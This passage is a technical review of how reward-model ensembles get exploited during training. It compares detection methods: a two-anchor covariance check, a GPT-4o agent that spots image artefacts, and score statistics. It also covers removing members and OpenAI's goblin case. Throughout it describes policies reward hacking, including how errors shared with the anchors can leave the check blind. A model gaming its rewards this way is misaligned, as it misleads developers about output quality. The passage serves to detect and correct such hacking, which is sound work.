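The scores would be the same whether vivid pictures are better or every member overrates them, so adding members or collecting scores for longer does not help. To tell which is true, the developer needs either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2026, estimates quality by assuming a particular structure of hidden influences on the scores. In a small test by Afrin and Shihab, it did no better than the plain mean at choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems.

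### Checking an ensemble against two outside measures

A held-out judge's own errors, even when unrelated to the members', make an ensemble look less accurate than it is. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two outside measures of quality, which they call anchors. For each output, the developer calculates

gap 1 = ensemble's score − first anchor's score

gap 2 = ensemble's score − second anchor's score

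and then the covariance of the two gaps over many outputs. Each anchor's error occurs in only one of the gaps. If the errors are unrelated, they average out, and the covariance equals the variance of the ensemble's own error. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, a single anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623. The same calculation for individual members shows how large each one's errors are, so repeating it during training could show whose errors are growing.

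The method depends on a strict independence condition. For a given prompt, each anchor's error must average zero and must be uncorrelated both with the ensemble's error and with the other anchor's error. Without the last two requirements, the covariance of the gaps is

variance of the ensemble's error − covariance of the ensemble's error with the first anchor's − covariance of the ensemble's error with the second anchor's + covariance of the two anchors' errors

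If the anchors share errors only with each other, the ensemble looks worse than it is. Errors they share with the ensemble are more dangerous. Suppose the ensemble and both anchors overrate vivid pictures by the same amount, and this error has variance v. The expression becomes v − v − v + v = 0, so the check detects no error.

Afrin and Shihab therefore prefer anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge. Using judges from different model families does not guarantee independence. When they compared a reward model built on Llama with one built on Mistral, the correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

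They confirmed the two-anchor formula only in simulation. Their test on 80 pairs of mathematics answers used an exact checker as one anchor, and the allowance for sampling error was about 36 times the estimated variance. The full procedure also compares outputs for the same prompt, so a developer should include outputs from earlier checkpoints in that comparison too.

### An agent that recognises known artefacts

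Ba and colleagues look for the exploited member by inspecting the generated images. They first collected faulty images from training on each of their four reward models and had a vision-language model summarise the typical faults. During joint training, a GPT-4o agent compares new images with these examples every 100 steps. If it finds even a slight fault, it identifies the reward model whose artefacts are most obvious, removes that model and restores the previous checkpoint.

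| Member | Preference accuracy | Typical artefacts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | Pixelated texture, blur | Removal at step 600 |
| HPS | 72.9% | Oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes | Removal at step 200 |
| ICT | 87.6% | Overly smooth transitions, loss of depth | Stayed in training |
| HP | 88.5% | Edge artefacts, oversaturated colour transitions | Stayed in training |

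After removing HPS, the agent returned the run to step 100. It found no faults at steps 300, 400 and 500. At step 600 it saw pixelated texture, removed CLIP and returned the run to step 500. Training then continued with ICT and HP, without further faults, up to step 800, when the run switched to its second, "online" phase.

CLIP lasted three times as long as HPS even though it was less accurate. One likely reason is that its score was harder to raise. Training on a single reward had raised the HPS score on 88% of images but the CLIP score on only 53%. If the agent's diagnosis was correct, removing the least accurate members first would have started with the wrong one.

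GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples, compared with 87.5% for Qwen3-VL and 84.0% for GLM-4.5V, both open models. These figures do not separate noticing a fault from naming the responsible member. Ba and colleagues also do not report how many of the samples were faulty, and if most were not, always answering "no fault" would have scored well. If each check had an independent 9.5% chance of error, a run with eight checks would have a 55% chance of at least one mistake. Judging several images at each check should reduce this risk, and it would be practical because a check takes about 12 seconds and costs $0.015.

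The library of faults grows linearly with the number of members, while a full search over weights grows exponentially. Five possible weights for each of four members give 625 combinations. But building the library means training on each member until faults appear, and joint training may produce faults that are not in the library. The agent's instructions also require it to attribute a fault to a single member, even if several members cause it together. The descriptions for HPS and HP overlap, since both include oversaturated colour.

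### Scores during the collapse

When a policy exploits one member, that member's score may keep rising while the others fall. Ba and colleagues based their joint measures, JDR and JCR, on this idea. The run on CLIP alone only partly fits this pattern, because HPS and HP fell while CLIP rose, but ICT also rose.

To see whether simple statistics could replace the agent, they examined a run in which human experts had identified reward hacking caused by HPS from step 200 onwards. The table shows mean scores for 50 images of one prompt at each step:

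| Member | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 500 | Change from step 100 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 0.7835 | 0.8329 | 0.8729 | 0.8658 | +10.5% |
| CLIP | 0.2879 | 0.2673 | 0.2200 | 0.1592 | −44.7% |
| HPS | 0.2556 | 0.2528 | 0.2448 | 0.2238 | −12.4% |
| HP | 0.7792 | 0.7796 | 0.7802 | 0.7804 | +0.2% |

The experts blamed a member whose score went down. A developer looking for a score that rises while others fall would have suspected ICT and HP, the two members the agent kept. HP's rise looks tiny but equals about one standard deviation of its scores for this prompt, while HPS fell by almost four standard deviations.

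This is hard to reconcile with Ba and colleagues' own definition of reward hacking. They call an image hacked if people judge it worse than any acceptable image for the prompt, but at least one member scores it above the maximum an acceptable image can reach. When the mean HPS score falls this far, few images are likely to exceed that maximum on HPS. If these images meet the definition, it is more likely because of their ICT or HP scores.

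HPS may still have been responsible. The table covers one prompt, and the HPS score could have risen on others. HPS could also have pushed the generator towards saturated images at first, until the images became so distorted that HPS scored them lower. But the experts may have blamed the wrong member, since training on HP also produces oversaturated colours. Increasing the saturation of the step-100 images and rescoring them would show whether HPS or HP rewards oversaturation.

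The other statistics did not identify the exploited member either. Ba and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between each member's scores and a reference distribution. It more than doubled for all four members between steps 100 and 200, which indicated a problem but not which member had it. By step 300 it had fallen below its step-100 level for every member except HP, so an alarm with a fixed threshold might have stopped while the hacking continued. The policy's KL divergence from the initial model is a single number for the whole ensemble, so it can indicate when to check for exploitation but not which member to check.

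Ba and colleagues conclude that such statistics are insufficient. I agree that they can't identify the exploited member, but the mean CLIP score had fallen by 24% by step 300, a clear sign that something was wrong. Changes in the mix of prompts can hide such a fall, because scores differ between prompts. Mean CLIP scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 across three prompts at the same step. Developers should therefore track scores on a fixed set of prompts.

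### What the removals achieved

In their closest test of removal, Ba and colleagues add the agent to offline training, where the targets for each prompt are the scores on the Pareto frontier of 50 images made before training.

| Version | JDR, ICT and HP | JDR, all four | JCR, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training without the agent | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| Offline training with the agent | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
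| Full method, including online training | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

With the agent, twice as many images improved on all four rewards, even though training had stopped using two of them. The published rates are consistent with a test of 1,632 images, so chance differences between images cannot easily explain this gain. Variation between training runs could still contribute, because Ba and colleagues report only one result per version. The online phase accounts for 9.4 of the 13.9 points in the headline gain on ICT and HP.

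The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing members, because the agent also restores earlier checkpoints and removal changes the targets. If the rewards were independent, about 19 of 50 images would be on the frontier with four rewards, but only four or five would be with two rewards. Removing any two of the four members would therefore leave a smaller and more demanding set of targets, whether or not the policy had been exploiting those members.

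The study does not include a run that used only ICT and HP from the start, which would show whether detection during training was necessary. Training on HP alone comes close to such a run. It used neither the agent nor the special targets, and it did about as well on all three rates as offline training with the agent.

### Removing VQAScore from an ensemble of nine

Yuan and colleagues removed VQAScore because it gave too little useful information, not because the policy was exploiting it. GPT-4 rated the generators before and after the removal:

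| Generator | All nine members | Without VQAScore | Change | Standard deviation of repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 83.054 | 83.659 | +0.605 | 0.886 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 87.609 | 88.972 | +1.363 | 0.291 |

BrushNet's gain is less than one standard deviation, and its average score rose on five of the nine reward models and fell on the other four. FLUX.1 Fill's gain is more than four standard deviations, and its average score rose on all nine, including VQAScore.

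Even the larger gain may be due to chance, because repeated ratings of one generator do not show how much results vary between training runs. In the same study, almost equal linear weights raised FLUX.1 Fill's rating by even more (1.581 points), although they could hardly change the training pairs. Yuan and colleagues also chose to remove VQAScore based on earlier results on the same benchmark, and did not remove a different member for comparison.

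They suggest a trade-off between the diversity of an ensemble and the quality of its members. Removing VQAScore tested this only mildly, because two other members, CLIPScore and Perception, also measured how well the picture matched the text. Likewise, when Ba and colleagues removed CLIP, ICT still measured that match. Images from their full method beat the original generator's on CLIP only 43.6% of the time. The weighted mixtures that kept CLIP still reached only 44% to 47%, so keeping a member in the sum does not guarantee that the policy will preserve what that member measures.

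### Removal in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five judges for choosing among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The five together chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using only the judge that had done best on separate data gave 7.5% correct answers, while averaging all five gave 10.0%, though this difference could be chance. The single judge also overstated the quality of its choices more. The generator solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, and the experiment did not train a policy.

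*Atlas* (2026) reports the effect of removing rewards during reinforcement learning, although the policy was not known to be exploiting them. It trains a language model to direct questions to other models and tools, with rewards for the outcome, the format and the choice of model. Removing the reward for model choice lowered average accuracy from 59.4% to 56.3%. Removing the format reward lowered it to 53.3%, because malformed tool calls disrupted later steps. The policy needed the format reward to reach correct answers, even though that reward would look weak if tested only on how well it predicts them.

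The goblin case is a real example of removing an exploited reward, though it had no controlled comparison. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. It also retired the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for the drop in goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even without that personality. Gizmodo quotes the company's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the affected outputs as training data. Removing a member does not undo what the policy has already learned from it, so restoring a checkpoint and cleaning the data may matter as much.

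Some alternatives keep the exploited member. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies repeated rounds of reward model and policy training, found it most robust to train the reward model on the preference data from all rounds and restart the policy from its original checkpoint each time. Different ways of combining the reward models from separate rounds performed similarly. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) discusses routers that pick the most suitable reward model for each input. With a router, a member that judges poetry badly could still score answers about programming.

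### Deciding whether to keep, down-weight or remove a member

Before training, the developer should save the initial policy's outputs for a fixed set of prompts and every member's scores for them. At regular intervals during training, people or an independent judge can compare new outputs with the saved ones. If they stop preferring the new outputs while the ensemble's score keeps rising, the developer should test the members separately.

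| Finding on current outputs | Action |
|---|---|
| The member agrees with people about as often as before | Keep it |
| The member has larger errors than the others, but they follow no clear pattern | Lower its weight |
| The member barely separates the outputs, but the ensemble uses ranks or standardised scores | Remove it, or stop rescaling its scores |
| The member favours outputs that people reject, and matched outputs show that it rewards the fault | Remove it and restore a checkpoint from before the fault |
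| All members favour outputs that people reject | Stop training and collect new labels or add a different kind of member |

If the exploited member is the only one that measures an important quality, the developer should replace it, retrain it on labelled examples of the fault, or cap its score.

To test whether removing a member helped, the developer can train two runs from the restored checkpoint for the same number of steps, one with the suspected member and one without it. People then compare the two runs' outputs without knowing which run produced which. If they truly prefer one run's outputs 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. A true preference of 55% requires about 800. Repeating at least one of the runs with another random seed shows how much of the difference could be due to chance.

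The developer should also measure the quality that the removed member was meant to protect, using a judge that took no part in training. The remaining members need the same checks, since each now has a larger share of the weight and the policy may start to exploit another one. The developer should keep outputs and preference labels from the faulty period out of later training data. If people see no difference between the two runs, the suspected member was probably not the main cause, and the developer can restore it and test the others.
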